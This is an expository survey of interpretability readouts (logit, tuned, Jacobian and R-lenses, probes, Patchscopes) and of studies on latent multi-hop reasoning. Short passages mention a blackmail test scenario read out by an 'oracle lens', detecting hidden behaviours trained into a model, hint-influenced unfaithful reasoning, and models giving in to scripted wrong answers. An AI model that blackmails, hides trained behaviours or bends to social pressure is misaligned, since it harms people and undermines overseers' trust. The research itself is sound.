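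Researchers calculate J with backpropagation, the algorithm that finds derivatives during training. *Anthropic's J-lens* explains that each backward pass starts from one coordinate of the final state, at all positions at once, and yields one row of the matrix. A model with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts, although researchers run many of them together. They can also use far fewer prompts. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a J-lens made from ten prompts beat both older lenses at finding intermediates. Once J is ready, reading a state takes one extra matrix multiplication.

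The tuned lens and the J-lens are closer than Gurnee and colleagues suggest when they call the tuned lens correlational and their own J-lens causal. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the average later final state. An ordinary regression would then give the same matrix without derivatives. However, the proof treats the later states as a function of the one hidden state. In a transformer they also depend on other positions, whose contents are correlated with that state. A regression would pick up those correlations, whereas a derivative holds the other inputs fixed. The J-lens also covers all later positions, while the tuned lens targets only the next word.

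### J-lens vectors and J-space

Multiplying W_U by J(ℓ) gives a matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors, one per token. The lens scores a token with its vector just as a probe scores a label with its row of weights, but computing the vector requires no labelled examples. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the final rescaling multiplies each dimension by a fixed factor, which can be built into the vector, and divides all the scores by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged.

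The vectors also allow researchers to edit a state, for example by removing its "Peru" component or exchanging it for "Brazil".

A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as only the states that a few J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. A hidden state's J-space component is the closest point to it in this set, and these components account for at most 10% of the variation in the states.

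A word can rank high in the readout without belonging to the J-space component. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between the two measures in Qwen3.6-27B. The concept's weight in that component was exactly zero in 90.9% of the states.

### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate concept: two-hop questions, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, non-English questions and passages that suggest an unnamed idea. The intermediate was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one position in each prompt and checked whether the intermediate was among each lens's top k words at any layer, then combined the results for many values of k into one score.

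The J-lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and unnamed ideas but large for the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the unnamed ideas. In those prompts the next token was a line break or a full stop, and training a lens to predict that token does little to make it show anything else.

They also tested whether the model used the directions each lens found. In two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Using J-lens directions to swap one intermediate for another also changed the answer as predicted more often, in all three model sizes tested. Barez and colleagues describe the two older lenses as largely useless for intervention, which is too strong, since removing or swapping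 those lenses' directions did have a smaller effect.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to the hidden state | None | Learned matrix and constant | Average of derivatives |
| Finding known intermediates | Second | Worst | Best |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | Second at most layers | Best | Worst at most layers |
| Effect of removing the intermediate's direction (two-hop questions) | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |

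In these tests, better next-word prediction came with a worse view of the computation. The third row matters because researchers could easily mistake good prediction for a good view.

Which lens to use also depends on the layer. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the J-lens began to show intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. The logit lens showed them later, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next word. Similarly, in the Gemma example, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21, about five layers before "spider" appeared in the logit lens.

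However, the scoring gives credit if the right word appears at any layer, and it does not penalize misleading words that appear alongside it. It therefore measures how easily a researcher who already knows the intermediate can find it in the lists. Working out an unknown intermediate from the same lists is harder. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readouts make no sense to them, and they have not measured how often this happens.

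The choice of score can also change which layer seems to show a concept most clearly. Mazaheri notes that in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, moving from 25th place to first raises a word's percentile rank by only 0.0001. When he switched to a measure that better distinguished the top places, the layer where the concept was most visible shifted by about fifteen.

### Concepts longer than one token

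All three lenses can only produce lists of single tokens. When the unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed the fragment "phot". For a person's name, it may show a syllable shared by many other names. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has computed how many legs a spider has, or only that all three ideas are active.

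Gurnee and colleagues responded with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that led up to a chosen word without using it, then averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of those passages. They subtracted the average for other words and reduced the influence of dimensions that vary widely. This is essentially a probe made from averages, with Claude supplying the labelled examples. On 126 multi-hop questions, it found intermediates of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens covers only words chosen in advance (about 12,700 here), and it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does.

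Their "oracle lens" replaces the fixed list with a separate model trained to suggest phrases that match the hidden state. In a blackmail scenario where the J-lens showed only "black", its phrases included "expose his affair and". But it requires fine-tuning two extra models, and even after rescaling, its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the states.

Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024, uses a second prompt instead. The researcher copies a hidden state into a placeholder in a prompt that asks the model to describe or repeat what is there, and the model writes a reply of any length. Such methods can express ideas that a word list can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the original state. Two-hop questions carry a particular risk. If the copied state contains only "Machu Picchu",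 the model could retrieve "Peru" while it processes the second prompt, even if it never did so during the first.

### Noise in the early layers

The J-lens may read early layers poorly because their states contain nothing the model could put into words, or because they contain such content in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open. Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, the error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from assuming normally distributed states were both larger for layers further from the output. This supports the second explanation.

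Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers. Their R-lens keeps the model's computation the same but simplifies how derivatives pass through it, for example by treating the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens.

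"Japan" could appear so early only because it is associated with sushi, so Blank and colleagues also removed each lens's directions for the intermediates on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly all the models they tested, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens ones, which suggests that the models were using the R-lens directions. The R-lens's advantage at finding intermediates grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. It may also depend on the task. *U-Space* (2026) used both lenses to detect when a model is uncertain, and the R-lens was no better than the J-lens in the early layers.

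These improvements move away from the original idea. The simplified derivatives no longer give the actual effect of a small change, so the case for the R-lens rests on its results. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which goes further. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, calculates an average Jacobian for each, and combines the eight using weights fitted on questions with known intermediates, which requires labels. The J++-lens was still useful for a very different task, finding hidden behaviours trained into a model. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for them in the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and the J++-lens ranked the relevant words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings.

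### Which derivatives to include

The formula uses the final layer, but Gurnee and colleagues usually took derivatives of the state one layer earlier because they had noticed that the last layer sometimes added meaningless words to the readouts. Choosing a layer by looking at readouts could favour results that merely look sensible, but they also tested five versions of the lens on prompts with known intermediates. The versions performed similarly, and targeting the earlier layer gave a small advantage.

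Another version of the J-lens counts only a hidden state's effect on the output at its own position and ignores later positions. A researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper pointed out that this version was only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the J-lens's advantage in these tests therefore seems to come from considering later words, although the paper presents it mainly as a correction for changes in coordinates. According to the paper, even the restricted version gives clearer readouts than the logit lens in the middle layers. The scores would tend not to show this, because an intermediate step counts as found if it appears at any layer, including the late ones where the logit lens works well.

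A lens that considers later words as well as the next one has a better chance of showing a bridge entity. "Peru", for example, is unlikely to be the word right after "Machu Picchu", but it might appear in the next sentence.

Yan and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B suggest that both kinds of effect matter. Using the same six kinds of prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate was among the top ten words. The full J-lens averaged 18.7. Using only same-position effects reduced this to 17.1, and using only later positions reduced it to 15.0. The average was highest, at 22.1, when they kept only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects, which implies that many of the other pairs add noise. They didn't include the logit lens, so these figures can't confirm or refute the reviewer's point.

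Layers add to their input, so J always contains the identity matrix along with whatever the model has learned. This shared component makes it easy to overestimate how much two J matrices have in common. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a cosine similarity of 0.509 between J-lens directions from the trained model and from a randomly initialised one, but only 0.008 after subtracting the identity's contribution.

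### A failed replication on GPT-2

The J-lens performed worse than the logit lens in an independent replication on GPT-2, which compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word on 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer (221st place against 220th). The first J-lens used only 30 text sequences, but increasing this to 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where hidden states tend to be unusual, improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

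Two facts weaken this result as evidence against the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens does worst at predicting the next word, and the test used small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. A second test provides stronger evidence. The J-lens is supposed to show what a model may say later, but at the layer tested in GPT-2 small it was also worse at predicting each of the next five words.

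Neither test looked for unstated intermediate steps. Blank and colleagues looked for them in several larger open models, and their J-lenses often found them, though usually in later layers than the R-lens did.

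## When do a probe and a lens disagree about the same state?

A trained probe may detect Peru in a hidden state where the logit lens shows nothing related, or the reverse. Both methods score a candidate by multiplying the state by a row of weights. If they read the same layer and position, any disagreement must come from the weights, the list of candidates or the rule for counting a success.

### A lens is a probe with fixed weights

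Suppose a probe and the logit lens both receive the normalised state z = norm(h) and choose among the same K countries, each of which is a single token. Let W_K be the K rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to those countries. Setting W = W_K and b = 0 turns the probe, softmax(W z + b), into the logit lens, softmax(W_K z). Since the lens is one of the classifiers that training can choose from, the best choice can't have a higher cross-entropy loss:

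lowest loss over all W and b ≤ loss of the logit lens

Both losses are averages over the states in the test distribution. A researcher with unlimited labelled data from that distribution could get as close as they wanted to the lowest loss.

A probe and a lens can seem to disagree if they don't rank the same candidates. A lens usually ranks the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, while a probe may rank only countries. "Peru" can be the lens's highest-ranked country and still be outside its top 100 tokens, so the lens seems to have missed it even though the probe gets it right.

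The same argument applies to the tuned lens and the J-lens if the probe receives the state after their corrections. A probe on the raw state h can't reproduce a lens's probabilities exactly, because normalisation divides each state by a different number. In models such as Llama, the probe can still reproduce the lens's ranking of tokens, because this division doesn't change their order.

Johnston and colleagues gave a similar reason for expecting supervised probes to extract more than the logit lens: the lens is not trained on the layer it reads. But the inequality is only about loss, and a readout with a lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose one readout gives the correct one of two countries a probability of 0.51 on nine states out of ten and 0.4 on the other. A second readout gives it 0.99 on eight states and 0.4 on two. The second has a much lower loss (0.19 against 0.70) but is right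 80% of the time instead of 90%.

The inequality also describes the best possible probe, which may be far from the one a researcher can train. With only ten labelled states per person, a probe can overfit badly enough to do worse than a uniform guess, whereas the logit lens isn't trained on these labels and so can't overfit them. An L2 penalty reduces the overfitting, but it pulls the probe's weights towards zero rather than towards the lens's weights. The inequality no longer applies to the trained probe if the test contains people or types of prompt that were missing from the training data.

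### A layer turned by 90 degrees

A two-dimensional example shows how a lens can fail on a state that a probe reads easily. Suppose a model's unembedding matrix has two rows, (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for China. An earlier layer stores each state rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so the state for France is (0, 1) and the state for China is (−1, 0). Without normalisation, the lens scores the France state 0 for France and 1 for China, and the China state −1 for France and 0 for China, so it reads both states as China.

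| Country in the state | Hidden state | Lens scores (France, China) | Probe scores (France, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| China | (−1, 0) | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The lens predicts China both times, with a probability of 73%. If the two countries are equally common, it is right half the time. Its average loss is 0.81, worse than the 0.69 of a uniform guess. A probe can learn the weights (0, 1) for France and (−1, 0) for China. With these weights, it predicts both countries correctly with a loss of 0.31, and larger weights would reduce the loss further.

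A lens that turns the state back before reading it does as well as the probe. If the model's later layers make this turn, the Jacobian J contains it, and multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives exactly the two rows that the probe learned. But a model might use its representation of France internally without turning it towards the output direction. J would then lack the turn, and only the probe could read the state correctly.

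A probe may beat a lens because the layer is rotated, or because the probe has memorised which country goes with each landmark.

### Few labels, new entities and new prompts

Readouts that need no labels have the clearest advantage when labels are scarce. *Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt, and compared it with logistic regression probes on 12 tasks of extracting an attribute of a named thing. The method used no training data, yet it was significantly more accurate on six of the tasks. The probe failed completely where it had fewer than 15 training examples. These results are only indirect evidence for lenses, because the second prompt lets the model do further computation and a lens doesn't.

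A lens also covers entities the researcher didn't think of, whereas an ordinary probe can't predict a country missing from its training labels. Saurez and colleagues avoid this limit by using class names instead of labelled examples. In one test, they learned a transformation of the states using only January, March and the other odd-numbered months. The states for the even-numbered months still clustered around the vectors for their names. However, months follow a regular order, which may make the missing ones unusually easy to place.

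Probes can also fail when the prompts change. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes could do well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but they did worse on other kinds, especially those with long answers. The hidden states still contained information about correctness but encoded it differently.

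Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, found a similar drop with a probe that detects whether a misleading hint influenced the answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The probe's average F1 score across "yes" and "no" was 0.920 on the model's ordinary outputs but 0.775 when the model wrote a long chain of reasoning first. Retraining the probe on outputs with long reasoning raised the score to 0.894.

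A lens should be less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on labelled prompts of one type, but neither study ran a lens on the changed prompts to check.

### Names that take several tokens

A probe can use "Justin Bieber" as one label, however many tokens the name contains, but a lens scores single tokens, so it can show only part of a multi-token name. This affects most named entities. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that 87% of the names in a standard test set took two or more tokens, with a median of three.

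When a concept spans several tokens, researchers often look for its first token in the lens output, but "black" could come from "black hole" or "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that adding up the lens vectors for the tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" then get the same vector.

Morand and colleagues introduce the Entity Lens, which makes the model write out an entity's whole name from a hidden state. They insert the state into the model as if it were an input word, followed by a learned vector that prompts for the name. They train one vector per layer and keep the model's own weights fixed. The training inputs are hidden states from the last tokens of names, and the targets are the names themselves.

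Given only the hidden state, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the state seems to represent names differently. When Phi-2 also had the original text to copy from, its accuracy on names rose to 93%. How often a name appeared in a large collection of training text mattered more for accuracy than its length.

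The Entity Lens can also show entities that the text doesn't name. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it gave Paris for "City of Lights" and the Eiffel Tower for "landmark". That resembles finding a bridge entity, but as with Patchscopes, the model may have retrieved "Paris" only on the second pass. The Entity Lens gives only one name per state, so a researcher can't check whether the bridge entity ranked second.

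Morand and colleagues then combined it with something close to a probe. They trained a linear map from the hidden state for a landmark to the hidden state for its country, using just 50 examples, and had the model write out the result. The model named the right country for 74% of the test landmarks. The map predicts a vector instead of choosing from a list, so in principle it could produce a country absent from its training data. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a landmark's name made the name easier to recover but the country harder to recover, which supports the usual practice of looking for the country at the last token.

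*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes a different remedy, the Concept Lens. It generates candidate phrases from the question and the tokens that an existing lens ranks highly. It then derives a direction for each phrase from how the model processes it, and compares that direction with the hidden state. In one test question, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated step is "black hole". The J-lens showed only "black" from that phrase, in eighth place.

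Across 2,400 such questions and five models, the Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens, which has a fixed list of concepts, did so 21.7% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time, so most of its failures came from not having the phrase among its candidates. Because the question helps to generate the candidates, evidence about the hidden state has to come from comparing them with that state, not from the proposal alone.

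### A probe and two lenses on Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a probe with two lenses on Minerva-7B, a language model trained mainly on Italian and English. They asked it questions containing a falsehood, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. They used 25 facts and five ways of asserting each falsehood, for a total of 125 prompts, and the model answered 29 wrongly. For each error, they checked whether the hidden states still contained the truth, in this case "Paris".

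| Readout | What counted as finding the truth | Errors (of 29) | False alarms (of 20 true prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, layers 19–29 | True answer among the top ten tokens | 25 | Not reported |
| Logit lens, layers 19–29 | True answer among the top ten tokens | 21 | Not reported |
| Probe, layer 28 | Probe classifies the premise as false | 14 | 5 |
| Probe, layer 10 | Probe classifies the premise as false | 18 | 4 |

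Davide and Collovà describe all three methods as detecting the truth, but the probe learned to tell false premises from true ones and has no output for "Paris". They trained it on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, and paired each prompt containing a false name with a matching prompt containing the true one.

The probe and the lens therefore detect different things. The hidden state could show that something is wrong with "London, capital of France" without containing Paris, in which case only the probe would succeed. If the state contained Paris merely because the question mentions France, only the lens would succeed. A fair test would train a probe to choose among possible answers, but this would require labelled states for the answers in the test, which include cities, composers, planets and organs of the body.

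False alarm rates are also hard to compare. Davide and Collovà give none for the lenses because, they say, a lens produces a rank, not a decision. But they turned the rank into a decision by requiring it to be in the top ten, so they could have counted how often an equally plausible wrong answer ranked there too.

The choice of layer accounts for some of the gap. The probe's accuracy on held-out facts was 77% at layer 10 but about 61% in the layers where the lenses were used. The probe did worse than the J-lens at both layer 10 and layer 28. The difference could be due to chance at layer 10 (p = 0.12) but is unlikely to be at layer 28 (p = 0.013).

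The difference between the two lenses could also be due to chance (p = 0.125), and it depends on the cut-off. In the four cases that only the J-lens caught, the J-lens ranked the true answer eighth or ninth, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. With a cut-off of 25, the logit lens would have caught them too.

Cut-offs mattered more in experiments by Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*. They had language models answer two-hop questions, then showed them several scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer. When a model gave in, they measured how often the bridge entity behind its original answer ranked in the top 100, minus the rate for an unrelated entity. In three of the four models, this gap was 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24 for the J-lens but at most 0.06 for the logit lens. Without the cut-off, however, the logit lens also ranked the bridge entity above the unrelated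 one. It did so about as strongly as the J-lens in one of these models (Qwen3.6-27B) and slightly more strongly in another (Gemma-4-E4B).

### What removing the probe's direction did

Davide and Collovà also tested whether the directions found by each method affected Minerva's answers. They took the 25 errors in which the J-lens had found the truth, removed one direction from the hidden states in layers 19 to 29, and had the model answer again. Removing the J-lens direction for the false name, such as "London", corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction changed seven outputs and removing the probe's direction changed three, but neither corrected any.

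They conclude that a linear probe can decode something even if the probe's direction doesn't control what the model writes. That is possible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the two interventions remove different things. Removing the direction for "London" makes it harder for the model to write "London", whereas removing the probe's direction takes away a signal that the premise is false, which should, if anything, make the model more likely to accept the falsehood. A closer comparison would train a probe to recognise London and remove that probe's direction.

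The logit lens did about as well as the J-lens in this experiment. Removing the logit lens's direction for the false name brought back the true answer in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the J-lens, according to an automatic check. This is further evidence against Barez and colleagues' view that the logit lens is of little use for intervention.

### A probe and a tuned lens looking for the same bridge entity

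Hong and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to a like-for-like comparison because it used a linear probe and a tuned lens to look for the same bridge entities in three models. In a question about the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, for example, the bridge entity is Justin Bieber.

The probe was trained on single-hop questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is, to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. It was then applied to two-hop questions at the same position, and again where the name recurred in the first step of the model's written reasoning. A correct prediction at either position counted as a success. Success at the second position is poor evidence of an unspoken step, since the model may be about to write the bridge entity anyway.

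The tuned lens read the same two positions and, like the probe, targeted the first token, so neither could distinguish one Justin from another. But the probe was judged at one layer, chosen for its performance on validation data, while the lens counted as successful if the token was in its top 100 at any layer.

The two readouts agreed on 86% to 92% of questions, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that in most of these cases both found nothing. The probe found the bridge entity in only 11% to 21% of questions, so a lens that never found anything would have agreed with it 79% to 89% of the time. The figures for Qwen3-8B are consistent with the tuned lens missing about two-thirds of the bridge entities that the probe found.

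The choice of readout also affected their main result, which measures how well a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. They compared whether the reasoning named the bridge entity with whether a readout found it. Their score is again an average of two F1 scores, and a perfect match gives 1.

| Model | Agreement between readouts | Score using the probe | Score using the tuned lens |
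|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8% | 0.467 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 0.511 | 0.390 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2% | 0.448 | 0.450 |

Of the three models, Qwen3-8B has the best match when measured with the probe and the worst when measured with the tuned lens, even though its two readouts agreed most often. So few questions had a positive reading that disagreement on a small share of all questions was enough to reverse the ranking.

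In 32% to 54% of cases, the written reasoning included a bridge entity that the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models used shortcuts to reach these answers. But the probe used only one layer and was trained on single-hop questions, so it may have missed entities that the models represented. The tuned lens can't show which explanation is right, because it tends to skip intermediate steps.

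## What do probes and lenses find when a model answers a two-hop question?

For most of the two-hop questions Hong and colleagues tested, neither the probe nor the tuned lens found the bridge entity. Other researchers have found it much more often, and some have shown that changing it inside the model changes the answer.

### Looking for an unnamed singer

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for evidence that LLaMA-2 identifies Stevie Wonder when given prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of his name. To allow for the lens's bias towards certain words, they compared this with the log probability of the same token in a prompt about a different song,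 such as "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer of "Superstition", the log probability should be higher for the original prompt.

They did this for 45,595 prompts of 52 types. At the best layer, the original prompt had the higher score 71% of the time in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance. The song's title might raise the score for Wonder's name regardless of the question, so in another comparison they kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The rates were then 63%, 64% and 76%.

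A rise in the singer's name from 20,000th place to 15,000th would count as a success, so these rates don't mean that the lens displayed the name. The 71% comes from the last layer of the 7B model, where the logit lens gives the model's ordinary prediction of the next word. It shows that "Stevie" is a more likely next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'", but there are no later layers that could use the name to find his mother. The 63% is better evidence of an intermediate step because it comes from layer 20 of 32.

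For the second hop, they calculated which small change to the hidden state would raise the score for Wonder's name fastest. They then checked whether this change brought the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so for 61% to 65% of prompts at the best layer, compared with about 50% in a randomly initialised model. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

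The 7B model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, which Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues compare with a chance level of 25%. But if the two tests were independent, pass rates of 71% and 64% would give about 45%, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the two hops form a single process. Results were much clearer for some types of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a particular national anthem, the models passed the first test at least 92% of the time and the second at least 82%.

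In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded questions that a model still answered correctly after they deleted the song or the word "performer". They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite getting each hop right on its own. The table shows how often the bridge entity, here John Lennon, appeared at the last token of "Imagine", and the average layer where it first appeared.

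| Model (layers) | Found when the answer was right | Found when the answer was wrong | First layer, right | First layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

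When the models were right, the final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt, on average in a later layer than the bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it first appeared at layer 13.5 on average. One would expect this order if the model finds Lennon and then looks up his wife.

However, in most models the bridge entity appeared almost as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so finding it doesn't reliably predict whether the model will combine the facts. Biran and colleagues suggest that a model fails when it resolves the first hop too late. When the answer was wrong, the bridge entity did appear later in four of the models, but slightly earlier in the other two. The detection rates may also be too high, because the researchers inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt, generated three replies each time, and counted a single mention of Lennon as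 a detection. The model could also have retrieved Lennon while processing the second prompt.

### Small models trained on invented facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world, which let them control everything the models saw. The world had 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others. The models saw all 40,000 single facts and many two-hop questions. Each question gave a starting entity and two relations, and the model had to predict the entity reached by following the relations in order.

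After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of new ones. It answered nearly all the new ones only after roughly 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity at layer 5, at the position of the first relation. By itself, this is weak evidence of composition. The hidden states there are the same whether or not a second relation follows, and training on single facts had taught the model to output the bridge entity at that position. The lens already showed the bridge entity strongly when the model had only just memorised its training questions and could answer few new ones.

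The stronger evidence comes from causal tracing. Wang and colleagues changed the first relation in a question so that the answer changed, then copied the layer-5 state at that relation into a run on the original question. Early on, this rarely changed the model's top answer, but it did so much more often as grokking progressed. This suggests that the model at first linked whole questions directly to their answers, and only later learned to use the bridge entity to look up the second fact in layers 5 to 8.

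In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to study longer chains. They invented five groups of 100 people and used 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", to connect each person to people in the next group. A typical four-hop question asked for the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer. After training on two million four-hop questions, a 12-layer model answered new ones with 100% accuracy.

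They trained a separate probe for each hop, using states from every layer and token. Each probe's output was one of 100 people, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. At the last token before the answer, the probes recovered all three bridge entities and the answer, but their accuracy was low at the other positions. A researcher who checked only the tokens just after Jennifer's name could easily have concluded that the model skipped the bridge entities.

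The probes did this with about 24 labelled states per person, so a probe can work with few examples. However, Johnston and colleagues' probes failed to find the bridge entity in their small models.

To test whether the model used these people, Yao and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state at a given layer with one from another question whose chain differed in only one person. Suppose the other question reaches the same second person through a different first person. If the model hasn't yet found the second person at that layer, it will continue from the wrong first person and probably answer wrongly. If it has, the replacement should do little harm.

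Replacing the first person mattered most at layer 1, and replacing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3. Replacing later people had effects in deeper layers. This is the clearest demonstration of a model taking one hop after another, because the experiment shows both where each person can be decoded and when the answer depends on that person.

Models with fewer layers had trouble with longer chains, as one would expect if each hop uses some of the model's layers. On a smaller set of invented people, a two-layer model answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly, and a three-layer model answered 96%. Four-hop accuracy was 38% with three layers and reached 95% only with five.

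These models were trained repeatedly on the same kind of question, in the same wording, and needed a lot of training. Training on ordinary text puts far less pressure on a large model to develop such an orderly procedure for any particular pair of relations.

### Running the late layers' work through the early layers

If a large model identifies John Lennon only in its upper layers, the computation may already have passed the layers that store who his wife was. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at the same token position in a lower layer. The layers in between could then process the recorded state.

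Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some may succeed by luck. The method is also not yet a practical way to improve a model's answers, because nobody yet knows how to choose the right pair in advance.

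The result supports the view that some models run out of useful layers. It is weaker evidence about the bridge entity, because the recorded state contains all the information accumulated at that position. In the four LLaMA models, back-patching worked slightly better at the last token of the prompt than at the last token of "Imagine", so the extra layers may often have helped with the second hop instead of the first.

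### Replacing a spider with an ant

One of the prompts Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the model's middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

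The swap uses the J-lens vectors for the two words. Let V be a matrix with those vectors as its two columns. The first step is to find how much of each vector best accounts for the hidden state h:

c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and c contains two numbers, one for "spider" and one for "ant". The second step exchanges these numbers to give c′ and updates the state:

h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

Everything in the state that lies outside the two directions stays the same.

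Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original bridge entity. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to a hidden state can make a model answer wrongly, but it would rarely produce the wrong answer that the replacement implies. Luck could play a larger part in a few questions that have few plausible answers, such as those about numbers of legs.

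Another possible explanation is that the swap inserts the answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. The J-lens vector for a word reflects the model's tendency to write that word later, and texts about ants often mention six legs, so the vector for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6".

To test this, they swapped either the animals or the answers ("8" for "6") over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the animal swap worked only by inserting "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. A trace of the answer in the "ant" vector might still contribute to the swap's effect, but it can't easily explain why the animal swap took effect earlier. The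 comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it can't show how the model handled the other questions.

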